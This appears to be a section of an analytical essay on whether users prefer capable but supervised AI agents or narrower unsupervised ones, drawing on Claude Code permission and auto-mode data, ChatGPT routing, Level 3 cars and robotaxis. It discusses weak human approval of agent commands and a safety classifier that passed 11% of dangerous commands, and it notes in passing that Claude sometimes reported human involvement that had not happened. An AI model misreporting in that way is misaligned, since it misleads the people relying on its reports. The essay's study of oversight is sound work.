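People may also keep a decision when they would do better to delegate it. In a 2014 experiment, the economists Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz measured how much they give up by doing so. Participants could make a decision with a risky payoff themselves or delegate it to another person, and they stated the minimum effort they would require from that person before delegating. From these answers, the researchers identified two gambles that each participant considered equally good, one in which the participant made the decision and one in which the other person did.

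The researchers then asked the same participants what each gamble was worth when it involved no decision. On average, the gamble from delegating was worth about 17% more than the one from keeping control, so participants had wanted roughly that much extra to give up the right to decide.

In the worked example, a premium of that size would cut the share of tasks a user would give up to avoid supervising from 20% to about 7%. The supervised system yields $77.40 per task, so a user who wanted 17% more from a system that decides alone would need about $90.60, averaged over all tasks. The narrow system yields $97 for each task it accepts, so it could turn down only about 7% of them. But participants in the experiment were delegating to another person with interests of their own, and people may mind less when they delegate to a tool. The user of an unsupervised agent also still decides which tasks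 to give it and what to do with the results.

After their work on algorithm aversion, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran experiments in which people chose between using their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm, and were paid more for accurate forecasts. People were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. The size of the adjustment allowed made little difference, even when it was very small. People who could adjust the forecasts were also more accurate, because they relied on the algorithm more.

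This is encouraging for designers who want people to accept AI, but it doesn't show that people want to supervise it. Participants had to look at a forecast to adjust it, so they couldn't have control without supervising. Nobody offered them an algorithm they could overrule but didn't have to check. Research that Anthis and colleagues cite suggests that the kind of control matters, since people respond differently to supplying an algorithm's input than to being able to override its result.

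People also differ in how willing they are to hand over control. *Driver Heterogeneity in Willingness to Give Control to Conditional Automation* (2023) notes that little thorough research has examined why. It proposes grouping drivers by locus of control, the degree to which people believe that events depend on their own actions.

When an agent asks for approval at every step, the user has to supervise it to control it, because they can't decide sensibly without examining what it proposes. A user who makes the important decisions in advance can keep control without supervising. The bookkeeper could forbid an agent to pay any supplier more than $1,000, keep the power to reverse a payment for a week, and then leave it alone. A passenger in a driverless taxi chooses the destination and can ask the car to stop, but doesn't watch the road. Conversely, an employee who must read every page an AI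 writes, but may not change its conclusions, supervises the AI with almost no control over it.

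## What usage records show about coding agents and chatbots

People who use coding agents decide how much to supervise them each time they work. In Claude Code, they can approve each action, permanently allow some kinds of command, or turn off approval requests, and Anthropic can count how often they do each. Chatbot users make a related choice between quick answers and slower ones with more reasoning. Usage records capture these choices as people do their own work, which few experiments can match. But neither product offered a slower or narrower system that users could safely leave unchecked, so the records show how people avoid supervision when they don't have to give up capability to do so.

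### How supervision changes with experience

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question or the user stops it.

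Experienced users interrupt more often than new users, which they would not do if they had simply stopped supervising. Anthropic attributes the rise to a change in how they supervise. New users who approve every command can refuse a bad one before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt. Once users stop approving commands, they can correct the agent only by stopping it while it works. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

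Some interruptions have nothing to do with supervision. Claude itself sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Leaving out the 17% would cut the interruption rate to about 4% for new users and 7.5% for experienced ones, if both groups interrupted for the same reasons. Impatience therefore probably doesn't explain why experienced users interrupt more.

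Most turns were too short for anyone to walk away. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed over several months. Only the longest turns grew much. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. On most turns, switching off approvals therefore saved only a few clicks and some concentration. Models can now do much longer tasks, so turns may have become longer.

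The longest turns grew smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. But users may have had good reason to hold back. *Counting the Bandages* gives a rule of thumb that a person needs to see dozens of tasks in a row without a failure before leaving an AI alone. The gradual rise in auto-approval is roughly what we would expect if users were learning carefully.

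Anthropic's staff also supervised the agent less as it improved. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and they intervened an average of 3.3 times per session, down from 5.4. That fits the formula, in which supervision is worth less when failures are rarer, although the staff had presumably also got better at giving instructions.

### Approving commands but rejecting plans

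In August 2026, Anthropic published more figures on how people use Claude Code's permission settings:

| What Anthropic counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission requests that users approved | 97% |
| Proposed plans that users rejected | 39% |
| Interactive sessions that began with permission requests off | 25% |
| Users who had ever switched requests off or chosen "don't ask again" for terminal commands | 62% |
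| Active users of the command-line version who had written a rule allowing some commands without asking | 49.5% |

The 62% includes anyone who clicked "don't ask again" even once, so it overstates how many people habitually work without approvals. The 25% measures habit better, but it counts sessions, many of which can come from a few heavy users. The share with a standing rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules seem to have been very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any terminal command and another 43% were nearly as broad.

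Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click through without reading. The rate alone can't establish this, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of the commands were fine. Two other facts support Anthropic's interpretation. In its experiment with paid testers, people stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. The 97% also excludes users who had switched the requests off and commands that users had already permitted. The remaining users should have been more cautious than average, and the remaining commands less routine, yet users still approved almost all of them.

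Users scrutinized plans, which set out what the agent intends to do before it starts, much more than individual commands. They rejected 39% of plans, 13 times the rate for commands. A person could therefore spend 13 times as long on a plan as on a command and still make as many corrections per minute. Correcting a plan is probably worth more too, since a bad plan can waste the whole run. Users also know their own goals better than the agent does, but they may not know what an unfamiliar command will do.

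The 39% figure is better evidence that users pay attention to plans than that the agent plans badly. Users may reject a plan to change one detail, or because seeing it made them realise they wanted something else. People who ask for a plan probably also want to discuss it.

Claude Code's users gave up small approvals that rarely changed anything, but many still took part in the decision that shaped the rest of the work. Some respondents to *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* asked for similar selective supervision.

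### An automated check becomes the default

Users who found permission requests tedious could originally avoid them only by having no check at all. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action, and described it as a middle path between approving every action manually and skipping all permissions. It was first available as a preview for companies on one type of plan.

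On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team subscriptions. People who had already chosen a different default kept it, though some got a one-time offer to switch. Large companies and customers who use the agent through cloud providers still had to turn it on, while Anthropic gave their administrators time to review the change. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

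An update on 22 October extended the change beyond programming. From the following week, auto mode would be the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same kinds of subscription, though administrators at large companies would be notified first. People who don't program would then also start with an automated check instead of their own approval.

Users give up very little capability with auto mode, since the model is the same and safe actions go ahead. But at Gusto, a payroll software company whose engineers had been tempted to bypass permissions altogether, it blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. Auto mode's classifier uses some extra computing, which Anthropic charged for until August. Users who chose auto mode before then paid a little to avoid permission requests, but Anthropic has not said how many did.

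The classifier checks for actions that could do damage but not whether the code is correct, so it replaces approval, but somebody still has to review the finished work. Engineers at Adobe, for example, use auto mode to build web pages and get the result as a proposed change to review. For the bookkeeper, a similar automated check would stop the agent from deleting the ledger but not from matching an invoice to the wrong payment.

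Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% included a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But people chose their own mode, and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the overall rate of harm in either mode.

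Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that an automated check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that Anthropic's classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in its test. People who rely on it accept that risk to avoid approval requests, and users who switched the requests off earlier accepted a larger one. Both groups gave up some safety, but hardly any speed or range, to save their attention. The formula predicts that people will keep the capable system and stop watching it when they supervise badly and mistakes do little harm.

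### Other explanations for the pattern

Default settings explain part of the rise in auto-approval with experience. Until August 2026, everyone started out having to approve every action, so auto-approval could only increase. Anthropic acknowledges that some users may just have been adjusting the product to preferences they already had. Still, people tend to leave defaults alone, so those who changed this one probably disliked it. Now that auto mode is the default, the same tendency means that if most sessions run in auto mode, that will be weak evidence of what users want.

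The most experienced users are also unusually active. Someone who signed up in late September needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the study's publication in February. People who found the agent too unreliable had probably quit long before then. Part of the difference between 20% and 40% may therefore reflect who stayed rather than what they learned. Following the same people over time would separate these effects.

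Low stakes may matter more. Only 0.8% of the actions agents took through Anthropic's developer platform appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Programmers can usually test code, compare versions and undo a change before anyone depends on it. Suppose reading a request takes 10 seconds, which costs 17 cents for someone whose time is worth $60 an hour. If one command in 1,000 is harmful and people stop 13.6% of those, they must read about 7,350 requests to stop one, which costs about $1,225. That is more than most developers would lose from a damaged folder with a backup, but far less than a company could lose if its customer database were destroyed. Even after changing the default, Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems.

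How much people supervise seems to depend on the time it takes as well as the stakes. On the developer platform, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. If people supervised wherever the work was most important, the percentage would probably be higher for complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. Both percentages are upper limits, because Claude estimated them and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

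Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, since people use the agent more when they can leave it running. Counts of clicks and settings leave less room for interpretation than Claude's judgements about complexity or harm, but Anthropic chose which counts to publish. It did not report, for example, how many people turned requests off and later back on. However, the independent survey by Salerno and colleagues supports the same conclusion.

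Programming may also be a poor guide to other work because software is unusually easy to test. Checking a legal opinion can take as much expertise as writing it, and a lawyer who stops supervising an agent may have nothing like a failed software test to reveal its mistakes.

### OpenAI's automatic routing

People may be more willing to wait for a better answer than OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT first suggests. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router that sent each question to either a fast model or a slower "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before answering. Before that, users had to pick a model from a menu, and most did not know that the models differed.

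According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said shortly after the launch that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%. Among subscribers to Plus, a paid plan, it rose from 7% to 24%. Because the software chose the model, these increases don't show that people wanted slower answers, only that few had been choosing reasoning models by hand.

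Four months later, OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers to Go, its $5 plan. OpenAI said in its 11 December release note, quoted by Gizmodo, that it was making the change "to maximize choice". These users would get the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default and could still select a reasoning model themselves. Subscribers to the more expensive plans kept the router.

The Decoder reports that a source told WIRED the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because reasoning models could take minutes to reply. OpenAI told WIRED that feedback showed free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. The claim about daily use rests on one unnamed source, and neither the size of the drop nor how OpenAI measured it is public.

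If 7% of free users got a slow answer on a given day, about one in seven of them would have had to stay away for total use to fall by 1%. That is possible, but it would be a large reaction to a wait of a few minutes. Other problems with the launch may have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported complaints that the routing was buggy and inconsistent, and OpenAI soon fixed faults in the routing and brought back an older model for some paying users. People who left because the answers were unpredictable were objecting to unreliability, not slowness.

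OpenAI also stood to save money by withdrawing the router. Reasoning models use more computing power per answer, and the router had increased free users' use of them at least sevenfold. Gizmodo interpreted the withdrawal as a cost cut. That would explain why the plans that bring in the most money kept the router. Users' impatience would also explain it, if people who pay more ask harder questions and are more willing to wait. The reported fall in daily use is the main reason to think cost wasn't the only motive.

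### Impatience or indifference to accuracy

People who leave during a two-minute wait, or who press the "Answer now" button that OpenAI added to cut a model's thinking short, may not care whether the answer is right, or they may care a good deal but not enough to sit in front of a screen for two minutes. Only those who care would welcome a slow answer that arrived while they were doing something else.

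Time spent waiting for a chatbot often costs a user nearly as much as time spent working, because the wait is too short to start another task. For someone whose attention is worth $60 an hour, a two-minute wait at the screen costs $2. If they could do something else in the meantime and the delay cost only $5 an hour, the same wait would cost 17 cents. So a user could reject a slow chatbot and still accept a bookkeeping agent that takes all night.

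The slower model also wasn't certain to save its users any checking. Its answers were supposed to be better, but nobody told users they could rely on them without looking anything up. Users who would have checked either model's answer had little reason to wait, and those who would have checked neither, perhaps because the question was about a film, may not have noticed the improvement. By not waiting, both groups gave up accuracy but not a chance to avoid supervision.

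The same person can also want a quick answer to one question and a careful answer to another. A TechRadar writer reports getting distracted after waiting more than 10 seconds, but would still choose the slower setting for a complete answer to a complex question, such as how long computer memory will stay expensive. A router meant to separate these questions automatically can estimate how hard a question looks, but not how soon the user needs the answer.

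OpenAI has since given users more control over how long they wait. In March 2026, it simplified the menu for paying users and moved automatic switching into a settings panel (Devicebase, *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT*, 2026). TechRadar described the setting as on by default, but according to the release note, it would be on for people whose last chat had used it.

According to OpenAI, Go subscribers could manually turn on reasoning in GPT-5.5 for up to 10 messages every five hours. A limit like that makes low use of reasoning models hard to interpret, because it reflects both people who didn't want slower answers and people who had reached the limit.

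OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced two more controls in August. Free users got a Think button for harder questions, and Plus and Pro subscribers got a slider that sets how much thought goes into each answer. Free users also got unlimited text chats, so OpenAI was evidently willing to spend more on them. But it gave them a button instead of announcing the router's return, which suggests it still saw a problem with making users wait when they hadn't asked for more thought.

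The fast models also improved. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that in its own test of financial, medical and legal questions, answers from GPT-5.6 Luna, the new default for free users, were about 62% less likely to contain a factual error than those from GPT-5.5 Instant. Users who had refused to wait for more accurate answers got them without waiting. As fast models become more accurate, fewer people have to choose between speed and accuracy, and they gain less by waiting.

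In October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) described how GPT-6 can start answering while it continues to reason or search, and add further findings as they come. This shortens the wait without reducing the reasoning. Whether people stay for the later findings could help show if they mainly disliked the wait or never wanted more than the first paragraph.

### What people pay for speed

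AI companies also charge extra for faster output from the same model. They charge by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. When Anthropic launched a fast mode in February 2026, it charged up to six times the standard rate for answers that came 2.5 times as fast with no change in quality, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. By June, Anthropic had cut the fast-mode price for its newer model, Opus 4.8, to $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. That was twice the standard rate, according to *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*.

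OpenAI charges similar premiums. OpenAI's *Speed* gives the rates for Codex, its coding agent, where a smaller gain in speed uses up a customer's credits at least twice as fast:

| Model | Speed compared with standard | Price compared with standard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5 times | 6 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | up to 2.5 times | 2 times |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 1.5 times | 2.5 times |

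Current premiums are in the same range. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* lists the faster version at $20 and $100. For fast output, Anthropic charges $80 per million tokens from Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest public model, and $40 from Claude Opus 5.5.

These prices imply how much a user pays to avoid an hour of waiting. Suppose a model normally writes 50 tokens a second, so a million tokens take about five and a half hours. At 2.5 times the speed, the user saves three hours and 20 minutes. On Opus 4.8, the extra charge for that output is $25, or $7.50 for each hour saved. On Opus 4.6, it was $125, or $37.50 an hour. Charges for input would raise both figures, and a user who also has to wait for tests to run would save less time.

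If a user's attention is worth $60 an hour and delay costs $5 an hour, fast mode was worth buying even at its original price for someone who sits and waits for the agent, but it isn't worth buying at either price for someone who does other work in the meantime. Anthropic similarly recommends fast mode for live debugging and other work in which a person waits for each reply, and standard speed for long autonomous tasks.

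The companies publish these prices but not how many people pay them. Anthropic charges subscribers for fast mode on top of their plan and has kept it through several models, which suggests that enough customers pay for it. The price drop from six times the standard rate to twice could mean that few people bought it at first, or that faster output had become cheaper to provide.

Users can also buy much higher speeds. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 14 times its standard speed. In September, OpenAI began offering a similar mode for GPT-6 Astra to subscribers on a new $500-a-month plan. The plan's cheaper version costs $200, but the $300 difference pays for more use as well as speed.

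Some of this demand for speed may come from having to supervise agents. People who have to approve an agent's actions or correct its course can't give other work their full attention while it runs, so a faster agent also shortens the supervision. If they could leave it alone, they would have much less reason to pay for speed. Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, already uses auto mode to run research agents overnight, and its engineers review the finished changes in the morning. An agent that took twice as long might suit Nuro just as well if it still finished before the engineers arrived.

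But even an agent reliable enough to be left alone can hold up work if it is slow. Researchers at OpenAI also used to start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next day. Nobody had to watch the overnight runs, but the researchers needed the results of each one to decide what to try next. With Ultrafast mode, OpenAI reports, they can go through several rounds in one working day.

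## What car buyers chose: eyes-off driving within narrow limits or supervised driving almost anywhere

For about two years, buyers of some luxury cars could get something close to a limited system that was safe to leave alone, an option that users of coding agents and chatbots did not have. Mercedes-Benz and BMW sold Level 3 systems that let drivers stop watching the road in slow motorway traffic, while Tesla and others sold Level 2 systems that worked on far more roads but needed constant supervision. In 2026 Mercedes-Benz and BMW dropped their Level 3 systems, and Tesla's supervised system gained several hundred thousand customers.

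The car market is the closest thing to a market test of the bookkeeper's choice, because buyers spent their own money. But the eyes-off (Level 3) systems were expensive and owners could rarely use them, so their failure is weaker evidence than it first appears about how much people want to stop supervising.

### Drive Pilot and Personal Pilot

Mercedes introduced Drive Pilot to the US in late 2023, on its S-Class and electric EQS sedans. Dnistran reports in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that it worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph, in daylight and good weather, and where the car could read the road markings. It usually needed a car ahead to follow. Buyers had to order the right hardware and then pay $2,500 a year. An owner in Los Angeles could use the system in a traffic jam on the way to work, but not once the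 traffic cleared.

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 had similar limits. It became an option on the 7 Series in Germany in March 2024 and worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h (37 mph). It also worked in the dark (BMW Group, 2023), unlike Drive Pilot in the US. But according to BMWBlog, it did not work in construction zones, in rain or in wintry weather below 3°C. BMWBlog gives the price as €5,110, while heise online's *Autonomous Driving* gives it as €6,000.

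Even within these limits, drivers had to be ready to take over, typically with about 10 seconds' notice. Until then, drivers in Germany may watch a film or read a book but can't go to sleep, according to heise online. The bookkeeper wouldn't have to check an equivalent agent's work but might have to answer it within 10 seconds at any moment, so they could read a magazine while it ran but couldn't go to a meeting.

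### The supervised replacements

Both companies now focus on systems that do more but require the driver to watch. BMW's new Level 2 system costs €1,450 on its iX3, less than a third of Personal Pilot's price. S&P Global, which sells forecasts to the car industry, reports that BMW's supervised technology allows hands-off motorway driving at up to 130 km/h, more than twice Personal Pilot's limit, and can respond to traffic lights in town.

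Mercedes's replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, drives from a parking lot to a destination, including through city junctions, while the driver supervises. Mercedes announced the US version in January 2026 at $3,950 for three years, according to Claims Journal's *Mercedes to Offer Autonomous Driving Tech for US City Streets* (2026). That is about $1,320 a year, roughly half the Drive Pilot subscription. It costs $2,000 more than Mercedes's basic driver-assistance package, according to Edmunds.

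Reports disagree about whether the new system uses lidar, a laser distance sensor that was one of Drive Pilot's more expensive parts. WardsAuto lists a lidar sensor, but Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO* lists only ten cameras, five radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors, which add up to its stated total of 27 sensors. J.D. Power also reports that the system has no lidar, which makes it affordable on a cheaper car such as the CLA.

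| System | Driver must watch the road | Where it works | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes Drive Pilot (US) | No | Certain highways in two states, up to 40 mph, by day in good weather | $2,500 a year, plus hardware |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | No | German motorways, up to 37 mph, in dry and mild weather | €5,110 to €6,000 once |
| BMW's Level 2 system | Yes | Motorways up to 81 mph, some help in town | €1,450 once |
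| Mercedes MB.Drive Assist Pro | Yes | Highways and city streets | $3,950 for three years |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Yes | Most roads, where regulators allow it | $99 a month |

American Mercedes buyers have not yet been able to buy the supervised system. Mercedes already sells it in China and planned to launch it in the US in 2026, but now expects to do so in the first half of 2027. Mercedes therefore withdrew Drive Pilot because of what it expected customers to want, before it could see whether American drivers would buy the supervised system.

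### How many people pay for Tesla's supervised system

In the third quarter of 2026, buyers chose Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, with more than 75% of new Teslas in North America, up from 55% in the previous quarter. According to Stumpf's *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD*, 1.74 million customers worldwide had FSD, 67% more than a year earlier. About half subscribe for $99 a month, and the rest bought it outright.

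Most Tesla owners still don't have FSD. Tesla has delivered more than 10 million cars, according to 苏 (2026), *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, a Chinese report on the same results. About 17% of those cars therefore have FSD. A year earlier the share was about 12%, based on figures in Tesla's second-quarter filing. The share among people who could buy FSD is higher, because the 10 million includes scrapped cars and cars in countries where FSD is not available.

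The 75% may overstate lasting demand. Every new car comes with a free month, and Tesla says people sign up anyway, but it has not published how many later cancel. People who have FSD do seem to use it. Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) reported that drivers had covered more than six billion miles with it by October 2025. In Europe, where approval is recent, more than 100,000 users have driven over 160 million kilometres, or roughly 1,600 each.

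Some of these customers were paying for a car they would not have to watch. Tesla sold FSD for years on the promise that it would eventually drive unsupervised, and many people who bought it outright are still waiting. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla has acknowledged that cars with its older Hardware 3 computer can't support the unsupervised version. Owners of those cars have asked when they will get a free upgrade, but Tesla has not yet answered.

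Monthly subscriptions are better evidence of demand for supervised driving, because someone who wanted only the unsupervised version could wait and subscribe when it arrived. Around 870,000 people pay $1,188 a year for a system that drives almost anywhere but that they must supervise. They evidently find it worth having even though it doesn't free their attention. This agrees with the hypothetical choices, in which households valued partial automation more than the further step to full automation.

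Few of these people turned down Drive Pilot, though. Mercedes offered it only on two expensive sedans and charged more than twice the price of FSD for it. An FSD subscriber may never have considered it, or may have picked a Tesla for its price, range or charging network.

### Weak demand and other causes

BMW's head of research and development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand "was not at a stage where we could be profitable", and that BMW would return to higher levels of automation once there was a workable business model. Tobias Mueller, a Mercedes spokesperson, said the company did not want to sell a system without much benefit to customers, and expected a much better one within two or three years. The carmaker Stellantis had already shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025, citing high costs, the difficulty of validating the system and limited consumer interest.

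Post's explanation is as much about cost as about demand. Level 3 requires lidar, more computing power and much more testing, so a carmaker needs more buyers, or a higher price, to break even. With cheaper sensors, the same number of buyers might have been enough.

Liability added to the cost of Level 3 systems, because the manufacturer is responsible for accidents while the system is driving. At Level 2, the driver remains responsible. In the formula, this means the manufacturer, not the user, bears the loss from an uncaught failure at Level 3, which should make the system more attractive to buyers. It evidently did not attract enough of them, perhaps because few knew about it or because they saw little risk in a traffic jam at 35 mph.

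Regulation held Drive Pilot back in the US, where Mercedes needed each state's approval and got it in only two. Regulation is a weaker explanation for BMW, which sold Personal Pilot in Germany, one of the few countries to have written the international Level 3 rules into law. Those rules now permit speeds of up to 130 km/h, but BMW's system never exceeded 60 km/h. Mercedes raised Drive Pilot's limit in Germany to 95 km/h (59 mph) but still dropped the system. S&P Global notes that conditions and geography continued to constrain Drive Pilot after the limit was raised.

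Mercedes also lost its lidar supplier, Luminar. It ended the contract because Luminar had not met the terms, and Luminar later went bankrupt. Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, argues that losing the supplier effectively prevented Mercedes from expanding the system. But BMW made the same decision within months and did not cite a supplier as the reason.

Both systems had narrow limits and a high price. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) says both companies consider Level 3 expensive and usable in only a few situations. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) argues that BMW's explanation leaves out how much the limits and the price had kept demand down. It adds that BMW had "managed rather than solved" the problem of handing control back to the driver.

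The withdrawals show that too few people would pay thousands of dollars to look away from the road in traffic jams. They don't show that drivers like supervising or would refuse a system that let them look away for most of a journey.

### Whether drivers of supervised cars watch the road

An eyes-off system is worth less to drivers who already look away in a supervised car. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent a month studying people who drove with Volvo's Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that they were distracted more than 30% of the time while using it, and were much more likely to check their phones or eat than when driving without it. Some multitasked more as the weeks went by, while others did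 so from the start.

That study had 29 volunteers, Malay Mail (2024) reported. A second study followed 14 people who had never used a system like Tesla's Autopilot as they drove a 2020 Model 3 for a month. When the car reminded them to pay attention, they responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel. IIHS found that many quickly learned how often the reminders came, so they could meet the system's requirements without necessarily watching the road.

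IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, an earlier study of Pilot Assist, found a similar change with experience. Over the first month, drivers became more than twice as likely to seem disengaged. By then, they were also over 12 times more likely to let go of the wheel completely than when they drove manually.

Like the coding-agent users who switched off permission requests, these drivers kept the capable system and supervised it less. If drivers already spend 30% of their driving time on something else, a Level 3 car frees at most the other 70%. Drivers who supervise less take a risk that the carmaker has warned against, but most trips end safely, so the habit rarely does visible harm.

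These studies were small, and the cars are now old. Newer supervised systems can be harder to fool. BMW's iX3, for example, won't set off at a green light if its camera detects that the driver isn't paying attention. Stricter monitoring makes supervised driving safer but more tiresome, which should make drivers more willing to pay for a car they don't have to watch.

### Robotaxis

Passengers in driverless taxis don't supervise the driving, and in several US cities they pay slightly more than they would for a ride with a human driver. Obi, an app that compares ride-hailing services, analysed nearly 95,000 rides in San Francisco and the South Bay between late November 2025 and 1 January 2026. The fares below come from Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026), and the waiting times come from The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*.

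| Service | Average fare | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $19.69 | 5.7 minutes |
| Uber | $17.47 | 3.2 minutes |
| Lyft | $15.47 | 5.1 minutes |
| Tesla, with an employee on board | $8.17 | 15.3 minutes |

Waymo's average fare was 13% higher than Uber's and 27% higher than Lyft's. In Obi's first study in 2025, Waymo cost 31% more than Uber and 41% more than Lyft, according to In Business Phoenix's *First In-Depth Analysis of Waymo’s Entry into the Rideshare Market Released*. Waymo has since cut its prices, while Uber and Lyft have raised theirs. Sherwood News reports that the premium has nearly disappeared for longer trips.

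Riders don't pay this premium to avoid supervising, because an Uber passenger doesn't watch the road either. Some may pay extra for a smoother ride or for the privacy of a car without a stranger driving, and Obi found that people would pay for the novelty. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) found that the riders it interviewed in China liked knowing that the car would not take a detour or ask for an extra fee.

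Robotaxis are better evidence that people will accept an unsupervised system with limits. Waymo operates only in certain areas, and its cars took about two and a half minutes longer to arrive than Uber's. Yet the data company YipitData estimated that robotaxis took 15% of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix (reported in Darth Sahara, 2026, *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*). Their share of trips is presumably a little lower, since their fares are higher.

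Trust also seems to be growing. Obi (2026) found that 63% of people in states with robotaxis were comfortable with autonomous vehicles, compared with 35% in spring 2025. Safety was still their biggest concern.

Obi's chief executive, Ashwini Anburajan, said ride-hailing customers are impatient and that waiting times "matter significantly". Riders who took a Tesla instead of a Waymo saved an average of $11.52 but waited almost 10 minutes longer, a saving of about $72 for each extra hour of waiting. Tesla had about 156 cars in the area and Waymo had roughly 1,000, so the fares and waits don't show how many riders would accept a longer wait for a lower fare if both services were easy to find.

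In June 2026, Waymo began offering its most frequent riders a membership with priority pickups (Waymo, 2026). It costs $29.99 a month, according to *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders* (Popa, 2026). But members also get 10% of their fares back as credit, so anyone who spends $300 a month on fares, or about 15 average rides, recovers the fee even if they don't value a shorter wait.

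### How narrow is too narrow

Drive Pilot's buyers needed to use it for roughly 100 hours a year, or 24 minutes every working day, to justify its price of $2,500 a year. This estimate assumes that their time is worth $60 an hour and that riding in an autonomous car makes time 41% less costly than driving, as one of the travel-time studies found among commuters. An hour of free attention on the road is then worth about $25. All of those hours have to be in slow traffic on an approved highway, in daylight and good weather. Some Los Angeles commuters may manage that, but few other people would.

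Personal Pilot needs less use to break even. Over five years of ownership, €5,110 is about €1,020 a year, so a buyer who values time at €25 an hour would need 10 minutes of suitable traffic every working day. Both thresholds are probably too low, because the calculation compares Level 3 with driving by hand, and these buyers could have bought a cheaper supervised system that already did most of the driving. Having to stay ready to take over reduces the benefit further.

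In the worked example, a user would give up between 20% and 39% of tasks for a system that needed no supervision. Drive Pilot was unavailable for nearly all driving, so the formula predicts its failure even for drivers who strongly dislike supervising.

Waymo's service also has narrow limits, but they inconvenience users much less. Within its area, Waymo drives the whole trip, so the passenger can plan to work or rest all the way. Drive Pilot drove for part of a trip and returned control to the driver when traffic sped up. A Waymo customer pays only for completed rides and can call an Uber for trips Waymo doesn't cover, whereas a Mercedes owner paid the same $2,500 however rarely they could use Drive Pilot.

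The same difference could matter for AI agents. An agent that finishes 80% of the invoices and declines the rest at the start leaves the bookkeeper free while it works. An agent that does 80% of every invoice and then asks for help does as much of the work overall, but frees much less of the bookkeeper's attention.

WardsAuto reports that Mercedes now plans a Level 3 system that works at up to 81 mph. It would need backup steering, braking and power, so it may not be cheap, but it could cover most of a motorway journey. At Drive Pilot's old price, a 12-minute motorway drive to and from work would be enough to justify it, if it also worked in the dark and in ordinary rain. S&P Global expects Level 3 to remain a niche until 2030, though it thinks the longer-term outlook is improving as sensors become cheaper.

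Tesla may provide a better test sooner. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said in October that unsupervised FSD would reach customers' cars "somewhere around Q2 next year". It will work only in approved areas and on the newest hardware. Owners could then have supervised driving almost everywhere and unsupervised driving within limits, in the same car. If Tesla charges separately for the unsupervised version, comparing its sales across approved areas of different sizes would show how much territory drivers will give up to stop watching the road.

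## What organisations choose when they deploy AI agents

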